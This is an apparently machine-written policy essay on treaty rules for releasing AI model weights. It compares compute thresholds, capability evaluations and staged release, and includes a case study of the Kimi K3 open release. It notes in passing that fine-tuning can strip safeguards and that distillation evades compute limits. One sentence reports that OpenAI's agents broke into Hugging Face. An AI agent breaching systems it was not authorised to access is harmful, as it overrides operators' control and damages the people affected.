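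The notes to Article XIII, like Miotti's draft, mention new prompting methods, which can improve old models without further training. The CTB could respond by lowering the limits on future training and asking companies to block a dangerous method on models they host, but people with their own copies could still use the method.

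## Drawing the line by capability instead of training compute

MIRI limits training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time a developer considers posting the weights, the model is finished and can be tested, so the main reason for counting compute doesn't apply to a transfer ban.

### What a compute line misses

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers, weakens the link between a model's abilities and its own training compute. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point, distillation produces a smaller model that keeps much of the large one's performance and runs on modest hardware. The journal also reports that a small specialised model routinely beats a large general one within a narrow field. This matters for a transfer ban because someone who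 wants to attack a power grid needs a model to be good at only one thing.

Suppose a company keeps test model D private and has it write a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. If D is built like DeepSeek-V3, writing them takes 7.4×10^19 FLOP. The company then trains test model A on the answers, which takes another 1.8×10^19 FLOP if A has 3 billion parameters. Including A's original training, the total is about 5.9×10^20 FLOP, which is below every threshold in Miotti's and MIRI's drafts. Under the rewritten Article I, with its limit of 10^24 FLOP, the company may not post D but may post the improved A, whatever A has learned.

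One answer is to count the computation behind a model's training data as part of its training compute. The essay *Keep the Future Human* does this, and if another model wrote the data, it also counts the computation behind that model. A's total would then include D's 3×10^24 FLOP, making A a controlled item. But a harmless spelling checker trained on a few thousand of D's answers would become one too. The essay stops the count where a person has significantly changed the data, and developers and regulators would disagree about which changes are significant.

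Training compute is also hard to prove from a published file. Weights show how many parameters a model has, but not how long the developer trained it. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 relied on the number of training tokens, which nobody can read off the weights. If an anonymous user posted a model, a complaining state might be unable to show that it exceeded a compute limit, but it could download the model and test what it can do.

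A compute threshold also covers models that pose little danger, such as a very large one trained only on weather records. And as training becomes more efficient, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) suggests this may make definitions based on FLOP unsustainable. The article lists other possible measures, including benchmark scores, revenue, number of users and number of parameters. Of these, only benchmark scores directly describe what a downloader could do with the model.

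### A vote on each release

In January 2026, the research group Forethought published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a plan for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and includes a treaty text in plain English. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites together.

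Unlike Miotti's draft and the articles of MIRI's, this text mentions releasing weights. It lists "When to release the weights of a model" among the major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founding members 15 per cent between them, so the founders would have just enough votes to approve a release without anyone else, and nobody could approve one without the United States. The essay's summary of the plan adds that two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, must agree, but the treaty text leaves that condition out.

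If a member state posted one of the project's models without a vote, the breach would be easy to prove, because the complainant would only have to show that no vote was held, without estimating compute or testing the model. But the rule covers only the project's own models. Members may train other models above 10^27 FLOP if the organisation approves and can check that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The text has no rule on publishing those models or any smaller ones. Even D's training compute is less than 1/300 of the limit, so developers could post all four test models.

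The text does not say who must evaluate a model before the vote, or what test they must use. Its preamble says that safe models have gone through extensive testing and cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. An expert committee may decide when a system counts as AGI, but it has no role in releases under the text. The text also does not say what happens if a released model proves more capable than its evaluators thought.

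The preamble also defines a secure model as one that nobody can realistically turn into an unsafe one. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a published model could meet that definition only if it had no dangerous abilities that fine-tuning could bring out. A government that lost the vote could argue that the release defeated the treaty's purpose, though a preamble doesn't usually create duties by itself.

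### Tiers of access

The Centre for Future Generations' policy report *Beyond the binary* covers models from any developer. It proposes that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set risk thresholds and testing methods. Developers would assess their models against these standards before release. Most models could still be published openly. If a model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, the developer could let credentialed researchers download it, as the medical database UK Biobank does with its data, or let them use it in a sandbox without giving them the weights. A model that could not be released safely would stay private.

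The report leaves the institutes to define the thresholds. It recommends safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough, but does not settle whether an institute must approve the developer's case before release. For models that turn out to be more dangerous than their tests showed, the report asks governments to set up teams that track and respond to misuse, but it does not provide for a recall.

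The report also gives an example of why a treaty would need one common test. Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and added protections. By July 2025, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, with public weights, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The Centre for Future Generations concedes that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so the scores do not prove that R1 was as dangerous. Under a transfer clause based on capability, two governments could each rely on an honest evaluation and still disagree about whether an upload was legal.

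Experts also disagree about what to measure. Two 2025 studies of biological misuse, one by the US National Academies and one by the RAND Corporation, examined different kinds of AI. The Academies concentrated on specialised tools for biological design, while RAND tested general language models and was much more alarmed. Both found that making a weapon still took substantial expertise. If negotiators relied on only one of these studies, they might write a test that missed either the specialised tools or the general models.

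### Scheduled releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, has the opposite concern, that American companies publish too little. Its October 2026 memo *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a bargain. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including foreign companies that distil their models. Laboratories that accepted the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

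The evaluation would come before release, and the laboratory could not do it alone. The memo's summary does not specify a pass mark or a remedy for a model that later proves more dangerous. It does call for models that are strong enough to beat Chinese open models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. The memo argues that such models are possible but that the range is narrow, so in effect a laboratory would need to keep its releases above one capability line and below another.

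The plan would clash with an NPT-style ban that used a compute threshold. If a scheduled model was trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, its evaluation would be no defence. The United States would also struggle to describe the upload as a purely private act, since its own law would have made publication a condition of legal protection. The plan and the treaty could coexist if both used the same evaluation to decide what companies may publish.

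### When a breach depends on a test result

A treaty could ban the transfer of any model able to give substantial help in making a biological weapon. In theory the breach would still be per se, because state responsibility doesn't normally require knowledge. A state laboratory that posted such a model would be in breach even if it had no idea what the model could do. But a developer can count computation during training, whereas it can learn about dangerous abilities only by testing for them. A limit is less fair when developers can't check whether they are complying, and few governments would accept one like that.

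The treaty could instead ban only the transfer of models that evaluators have measured as dangerous. Publishers would then know whether the ban covered their model, but uploading it would no longer be a breach in itself. The complaining state would have to prove both the upload and what a test had found before it. A developer that never tested its model could not break the rule, so the rule would give developers a reason not to test.

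A test result also depends on how evaluators run the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's abilities come increasingly from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. The same weights could therefore pass a test as a plain chatbot and fail it when connected to a web browser and laboratory software. A treaty annex would have to specify the tools and computing budget for testing. Even then, some dangerous abilities may appear only once people are using a model in the real world, as Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues.

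Discovering later that a model is over the capability line would not make the original upload unlawful, because the evidence at the time did not show that it was. But if a state laboratory then left the file online, each new download would transfer a model that the laboratory knew to be dangerous, so it would have to take the file down.

A government could also draw the line by comparing new models with familiar ones instead of using an absolute scale. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, predicted in 2026 that the most likely American restriction would ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully above the level of GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, though it considers any such ban a mistake. This rule would be easy to explain, and because GLM-5.2 is an open model, the line would roughly match what the public already has. But a new model may be better than all three at programming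 and worse at biology, and lawyers could dispute what counts as "meaningfully" above them.

Measuring capability doesn't reveal how people will use it, either. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The Manhattan Institute gives the example of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. The safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack, so its staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. A ban based on skill at cyberattacks might have deprived them of that model.

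### Making the test itself the duty

A better clause would ban the transfer of any model that has not passed a specified evaluation. Transferring an untested model would then be a breach whatever its capabilities, just as driving without a licence is an offence however well the person drives. The complaining state would have to show only that an outsider received the weights and that the model had not passed. A developer would know before posting the weights whether its model had passed.

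The table shows how three clauses would apply if a government laboratory posted the weights. "Distilled A" is test model A after training on D's answers. Distilled A is assumed to be dangerous and D harmless.

| What the laboratory posts | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on models measured as dangerous | Ban on models without a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, after passing the test | Breach | No breach | No breach |
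| D, never tested | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Distilled A, never tested | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Distilled A, after failing the test | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Distilled A, after passing by mistake | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The last column assumes that both models need a test, but evaluators can't examine everything. The Centre for Future Generations counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025, many of them small. The treaty would need an easy way to choose which ones to test, and training compute could provide it. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that laws have to identify which models pose the greatest dangers. Scholefield and colleagues also recommend a treaty in which a compute threshold triggers oversight and audits.

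Mistakes about large models would then be less serious, because a harmless large model would have to be tested instead of being banned. Small models would still be a problem. Distilled A would fall below any practical threshold, so its developer could publish it without testing unless the treaty also required tests for models trained largely on a larger model's answers.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a licensing scheme that uses both training compute and capability. Its brief for the United States requires a licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP. A version for other countries also requires a licence to build on an approved model, which is granted automatically if the changes don't significantly raise the model's capability. This works when the original developer hosts the model and knows its customers. If the weights are public, the regulator doesn't know who is changing them,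 and someone must check that a change is small before it can be approved automatically. ControlAI's larger plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build institutions to oversee AI, but the group's published summary of it does not mention the release of weights.

A required test is also not enough unless failing it has consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed American framework for this. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. In a treaty, a deadline like that would let a state escape the ban by underfunding its evaluators. Without a deadline, a slow evaluator could hold up every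 release indefinitely.

The choice of evaluator matters as much. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* suggests CAISI or private auditors, and would have them consult intelligence agencies, whose secret information may bear on whether a model is safe to release. That could work within one country, but other parties to a treaty would be asked to trust a pass based on evidence they couldn't see, from a government that might want the model published.

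Foreign evaluators would solve that problem, but sending them the weights would be a transfer. The treaty would have to exempt these transfers or have the evaluators work on the developer's own machines. The evaluators would also need permission to fine-tune the model, because people who download it will.

The United States has no such system for open releases today. NTIA urged the federal government in 2024 to set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available. But according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, the White House told American companies in August 2026 that its voluntary testing programme would leave out their Chinese rivals' open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory reviews for both open and closed models.

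A drawback of a clear rule is that once a model has passed, publishing it is lawful even if the evaluators were wrong, as with the mistaken pass in the table. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back, but accepts that they may be impossible to withdraw if dangerous capabilities are discovered only after release.

Staging the release would catch some of these errors. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a plan from Thinking Machines, an American AI company that supports open models, includes staged release along with safety testing and support for defenders. A treaty could require a developer to host a model for several months before posting the weights, so that evaluators could see what users do with it while the developer could still shut it down. Evaluators would learn less about what people do with a model after removing its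 safeguards, so a few vetted researchers would have to test that during the same months.

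## Kimi K3 and what a transfer ban would mean for open-model developers

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, offered access to its Kimi K3 model through its own servers from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Until then, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 or changed it for every user, but it lost that power once people had copies. K3 was among the most capable models in the world at the time, so a ban on transferring it would have had real drawbacks.

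### The model and its licence

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token.

Few people can run K3 at home. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* estimates that the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes in a compressed format, not counting the extra memory needed to run the model. A server with eight H200 chips has too little memory for that, but two have enough. MIRI's draft would let anyone own at most about that much computing power outside a monitored site, so a company could still run K3 in its own office.

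According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, the terms resemble the permissive MIT licence but add duties for large companies. A business that sells access to hosted models, and whose group earns more than $20 million a year, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The programmer Willison (2026) credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

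Moonshot published a 47-page technical report on the same day. It also released some of the software it uses to run K3 efficiently, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports.

### How K3 measured up

Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, combines about a dozen benchmarks into one index. K3 scored 57.1, the fourth-best result in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* puts K3 three points behind the best closed American model and six ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous open leader. K3 was also the first open model to top a public ranking for web development.

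The Decoder reports that a British test put Kimi K3's cyber skills far behind the frontier. The gap between open and closed models depends on what evaluators measure, so a treaty aimed at cyberattacks might have allowed K3's release while one based on general ability blocked it.

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exhausted its computing capacity. When the weights came out, Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Rogin and Frankel report that Chinese models, most of them open, handled close to 60 per cent of the text that OpenRouter processed, nearly triple their share in January. That figure probably overstates their share of all AI use, since most people who use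 ChatGPT or Claude never go through OpenRouter.

White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable and of training it on Nvidia chips that American rules keep out of China. Digital Trends found no public response from Moonshot when the weights came out.

### What each party would have to do

Suppose K3 came out after the United States and China had joined an AI treaty as its recognised AI powers. The treaty copies both halves of NPT Article I and obliges each party to prohibit and prevent transfers by companies. The transfer ban might cover the release of any model, or only of models above some limit. If weights count as information, publishing them might be only assistance to another state, not transfer.

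| | Every release is a transfer | Only models above a limit count, and K3 is above it | Publishing is at most assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Forbid companies to post any weights | Check models before release and refuse K3 | Avoid helping a particular state to get such a model |
| Moonshot | Sell hosted access only | Keep K3 private, or publish a smaller model | May publish K3, but risks trouble if it builds a model for a foreign ministry |
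| Hugging Face | Stop offering models for download | Remove K3 and altered versions of it | Nothing, for public uploads |
| Cloud reseller | Pass requests to Moonshot's servers | Same for K3, but may host smaller models | May host K3, with care over foreign governments |
| Fine-tuner | Train on the developer's servers and leave the result there | Same for K3, but may publish smaller models | May publish, with care over foreign governments |
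| Academic user | Use hosted access | Same for K3, but may download smaller models | May download K3 |

### If every release is a transfer

A clause this broad would end open-weight publishing. China would have to stop Moonshot from posting K3 and a student from posting a tiny model that sorts recipes. The United States would have to stop most of what Hugging Face, an American company, does with models.

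Under a transfer ban, Moonshot could still have sold access to K3, but it would have had to find all the computing power itself in a month when it was turning customers away. It couldn't have given K3's weights to the seven companies on OpenRouter, even under a signed contract, because each would be a recipient. A cloud company could have rented machines to Moonshot or passed its own customers' requests on to Moonshot's servers. K3's licence already treats relaying differently from hosting, since its $20 million rule exempts businesses that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts.

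Academics who study how a model reaches its answers need to see its weights. Under a transfer ban, they could do that work only on the developer's machines and with its permission, so the developer would choose who may examine its product.

Withholding a model's weights doesn't keep its abilities entirely private. If the American accusations are true, Moonshot gave K3 some of its ability by training it on answers from Fable, whose weights Anthropic never published. A ban on transferring weights would not cover those answers, so even the strictest ban on publishing would need separate rules against large-scale distillation.

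### If only models above a limit count

Whether K3 is a controlled item depends on which limit the treaty uses. Four possible limits come from Miotti's draft, the rescinded 2025 US rule and export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026.

Epoch AI's method for DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough estimate of K3's training compute. At six operations per active parameter, K3's 104 billion active parameters require about 6.2×10^11 FLOP per training token. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V3, 14.8 trillion, the main run took about 9×10^24 FLOP. K3 would be below Miotti's limit of 10^24 FLOP only if Moonshot had used fewer than 1.6 trillion tokens, which seems very unlikely for a model this capable. For comparison, ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates of roughly 2×10^25 FLOP for the largest Chinese training runs.

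| Limit | Kimi K3 | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Miotti's draft) | Roughly 9×10^24 | Yes |
| 10^26 FLOP (American rule of 2025, Chinese draft) | No more than about 2×10^25 | No |
| 2 trillion parameters (Chinese draft) | 2.8 trillion | Yes |
| A place in the world's top ten (Chinese draft) | Fourth on the Artificial Analysis index at release | Yes |

ChinaTalk explains why Beijing might want to count parameters. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so they build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time, and a count of training operations makes such models look weaker than they are. But developers choose the number of parameters, so a laboratory that wanted to publish a model could keep it under the limit, at 1.9 trillion for example.

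A limit on parameter count would also be the easiest for a hosting site to apply. Hugging Face could count the parameters in a file, but it would have to rely on the uploader to report the training compute. A fine-tuned K3 normally has as many parameters as the original, so altered versions would be just as easy to spot.

The top-ten rule is harder to apply. According to ChinaTalk, it covers general performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and how often people use a model, and the draft names no official ranking. A treaty with a rule like this could make an upload unlawful in July and lawful by December because ten better models had appeared, whereas Miotti's falling threshold makes old models illegal as time passes. The top-ten rule has some logic, since a model that many others have overtaken adds little danger, but developers couldn't know far in advance whether they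 would be allowed to publish.

Developers who could publish only models below a fixed parameter limit would also fall further behind the frontier over time. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba said in September it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If the limit stayed at 2 trillion, the best model anyone could download might soon have a fifth as many parameters as the best a company could sell.

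### If publishing is at most assistance

This reading is the most favorable to Moonshot. The company could publish K3's weights for everyone, because a complaining state could seldom name a country that the release had helped.

Government projects are easier to identify, because many governments announce them. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and developers have disclosed how they built 40 of those. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, and another four combined that approach with training from scratch. A complainant could therefore point to 23 government-backed projects that had benefited from an open release, but would still have to show that the resulting models were large enough for the treaty to cover.

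The assistance reading protects hobbyists and companies well, but it exposes governments that rely on open models to build their own AI. China could reply that it published K3 for the world and not for any of those governments in particular, but that reply is weakest against a ban on assisting "in any way".

China's own statements might count against it. On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). His speech was an act of the state, and under an assistance clause encouragement can itself be a breach, even though the speech would not make Moonshot's upload an act of the state. A claim based on the speech would probably fail, because Xi recommended openness in general and didn't invite any particular country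 to acquire a controlled model.

Moonshot's technical report and software could also count as assistance, because both help a foreign team build or run a similar model. An academic who published a detailed account of K3's training methods could raise the same problem for their own government if it had a duty to prevent assistance.

### China's draft licence

In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Cheung and Wang describe where Chinese policy was heading before the October proposal. They expect free release for basic models, a security review for the most advanced, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. Reuters had reported in early July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and that one option was to bar public release.

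The October draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model above any of the Chinese limits. ChinaTalk treats exceeding one limit as enough to require a licence, but The Straits Times describes an additional condition, that the developer trained the model on "important data", which Chinese regulators define as data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If that is right, a model like K3 would not need an export licence because of its size alone. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

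While the draft was under consideration, exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including any that had begun but weren't complete. A file that people are still downloading might count as an incomplete transfer. But the ministry said the controls don't cover technology already public through open release, so K3 can stay online. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

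The ministry also promised automatic licences for new open releases. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that exports connected with open-source development could go ahead once the company had registered them. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so.

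An automatic licence would not excuse a transfer under an NPT-style ban, so China would have to start refusing licences under the same system. But it would already have a register of large models and a legal requirement that companies report before they publish, which is more than the United States has for open releases.

The draft also settles a question that the NPT left open by treating a company that runs a covered model on servers abroad as exporting technology, even if nobody else can copy the file. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that selling access to the model over the internet doesn't count as an export. An American cloud company that wanted to host K3's successor would therefore need a Chinese licence, but one that relayed requests to servers in China would not. Chinese companies that use their own data centres abroad could get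 automatic licences.

### Mirrors, vetted recipients and small developers

If a treaty banned large models such as K3, most of the daily enforcement would fall on hosting sites. A government could punish a site for every banned file it holds, or only for files it leaves up after a warning. Under the first rule, a careful site would screen every upload and reject whatever it couldn't identify, which would most hurt people without a known company behind them. Under the second, a banned model might stay online for hours or days before anyone complained, long enough for copies to spread.

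*Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) describes a growing group of hobbyists, independent researchers and small collectives who compress, repackage and adapt open models so that more people can run them. This group would be the most exposed to a ban, because every repackaged copy of K3 they posted would be a new transfer and few of them have lawyers.

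A milder treaty could let developers give weights to recipients they had checked. Moonshot's licence already requires it to deal individually with large hosts, so it could add conditions on security and onward sharing to those contracts. It doesn't know its small users, who sign nothing. A big cloud company could easily pass a check, but a two-person company in Nairobi might wait months for one. To avoid this, a treaty could let an approved university or cloud provider hold the weights and give smaller users supervised access, including for fine-tuning.

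Small developers could still build on hosted models, but they would depend on someone else to keep those models available, as Fable 5's customers found in June 2026. A company with its own copy of an open model doesn't face that risk.

If a ban covered only models of K3's size, small developers would lose mainly the competition among companies that host K3, because almost none of them can run it themselves. The Manhattan Institute argues that such competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. K3's launch prices don't show this yet. Willison noted that on the first day most of the seven providers charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot's licence may also limit how far larger hosts can undercut it.

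### The July letter and Anthropic's position

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot posted K3's weights, a group of American companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter opposing restrictions on open models. The US government was then considering whether to limit American firms' access to Chinese ones. The letter began with 25 signatories, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

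The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and systems that the American military uses. They also argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This argument is stronger than the software comparison. Openness makes ordinary software safer because strangers find mistakes and everyone installs the correction. With an open model, nobody can correct or recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. But outside researchers can still find faults that the developer missed or hid, and publish them without the developer's permission.

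Many signatories also had money at stake. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Nvidia sells more chips if many companies build models, and that OpenAI defended distillation in the letter after accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. The newspaper still supports open models because they stop one government from switching off another country's AI overnight.

Anthropic didn't sign. According to the same editorial, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban and prefers controls on chips, compulsory safety tests and action against distillation. The editorial objects that these remedies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. Anthropic (2026) argues that the main danger is authoritarian governments having powerful AI, whether or not the models are open. It suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains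 in secret and gives only to the Chinese army.

A transfer clause modelled on the NPT would do almost nothing about that danger. The NPT lets the nuclear powers arm their own forces, and China could likewise supply its own army without transferring anything. The clause would have stopped the release of K3's weights, which American firms and foreign universities can inspect, while allowing a secret military model. A state worried mainly about rival armies would get more from MIRI's limits on training.

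The American government's testing programme has a similar gap, because it leaves out Chinese open-weight models. Testers need the owner's help to examine a closed foreign model, but they could have simply downloaded K3. If the treaty banned the transfer of models above a certain capability, the United States would need official test results to support a complaint about a Chinese release, and the programme wouldn't produce any.

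Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents the strongest case for each side. Only open weights let users own an AI rather than borrow it on a company's terms, but they also remove the gatekeeper who might have stopped a criminal. A transfer ban gives up user ownership to keep the gatekeeper, and that trade gets worse if the closed companies guard their models badly or use their position to restrict ordinary customers.

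### Poorer states and national independence

A government that can't afford to train a leading model can adapt an open one. Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, two days after the United States restricted Fable 5 in June. Under a ban, Rio would have had to rent access from a foreign company, the arrangement that had just failed Anthropic's customers.

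Open models don't make a country fully independent, however. Another article in Lawfare compares them with the telecom equipment that Chinese companies supplied cheaply to poorer countries two decades ago. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over a network it had come to depend on. The weights are also of little use without chips, software and engineers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe, too, would replace one dependency with another by relying uncritically on Chinese open models.

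The telecom comparison has a limit, because Moonshot can't switch off a model that Ethiopia has already downloaded. But Ethiopia can't count on getting the next version. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October 2026 paper by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interprets the Chinese draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. If open releases stopped, a country that had planned its AI programme around yearly Chinese models would have to keep using an ageing model, pay for hosted access or train its own.

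A treaty could make a ban fairer by guaranteeing poorer members low-priced access to hosted models, much as the NPT promises peaceful nuclear technology. Those members would still depend on each model's owner, who could withdraw access. Developing countries already complain that rich states neglect similar promises in the Biological Weapons Convention, so they would have reason to doubt this one.

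### A ban with a leading producer outside it

The NPT survived for more than two decades without France and China, two of the nuclear powers, which joined only in 1992. France had said in 1968 that it would act as if it were a party. China had made no such promise, and American officials later concluded that it had given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. That help went to one government, and about twenty years passed before a smuggling network sent such plans on to Libya. But a model posted by a single laboratory outside an AI treaty would be available in every country the same day.

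The consequences would depend on which country stayed out. If the United States joined and China didn't, the ban would have little effect on what people could download, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would let other countries lead in them. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Fable 5 restriction and advertised it as a model that no border could block. The episode shows how quickly a competitor can exploit a restriction. It doesn't show that the restriction created a new supplier, because Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight.

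If China joined and the United States didn't, the ban might work fairly well for a while, since the leading American laboratories mostly keep their best weights private for commercial reasons. But it would depend on those companies' choices, and scheduled open releases of the kind the Manhattan Institute proposes would defeat it.

Members could also try to keep outside models away from their own residents, but this would require a ban on receiving models as well as on transferring them. Hugging Face, cloud companies and large employers would probably obey, which would deter most casual use. A criminal group could still download K3 through BitTorrent and run it on two servers. The ban would then most restrict the users least likely to misuse the model.

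Limits on chips would do more, because they affect an outsider's ability to train the next model. If Moonshot did train K3 on chips it wasn't supposed to have, those limits don't work perfectly, and Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but no longer decide who leads in AI. Even so, a delay may make a transfer ban useful. A ban that left China out would keep an American model's abilities from the public only until a Chinese open model caught up. K3 was already close on general benchmarks in July 2026, so the delay might be only months. It could be longer for cyber tasks, where the British test found a much larger gap, and defenders could use that time to repair their systems.
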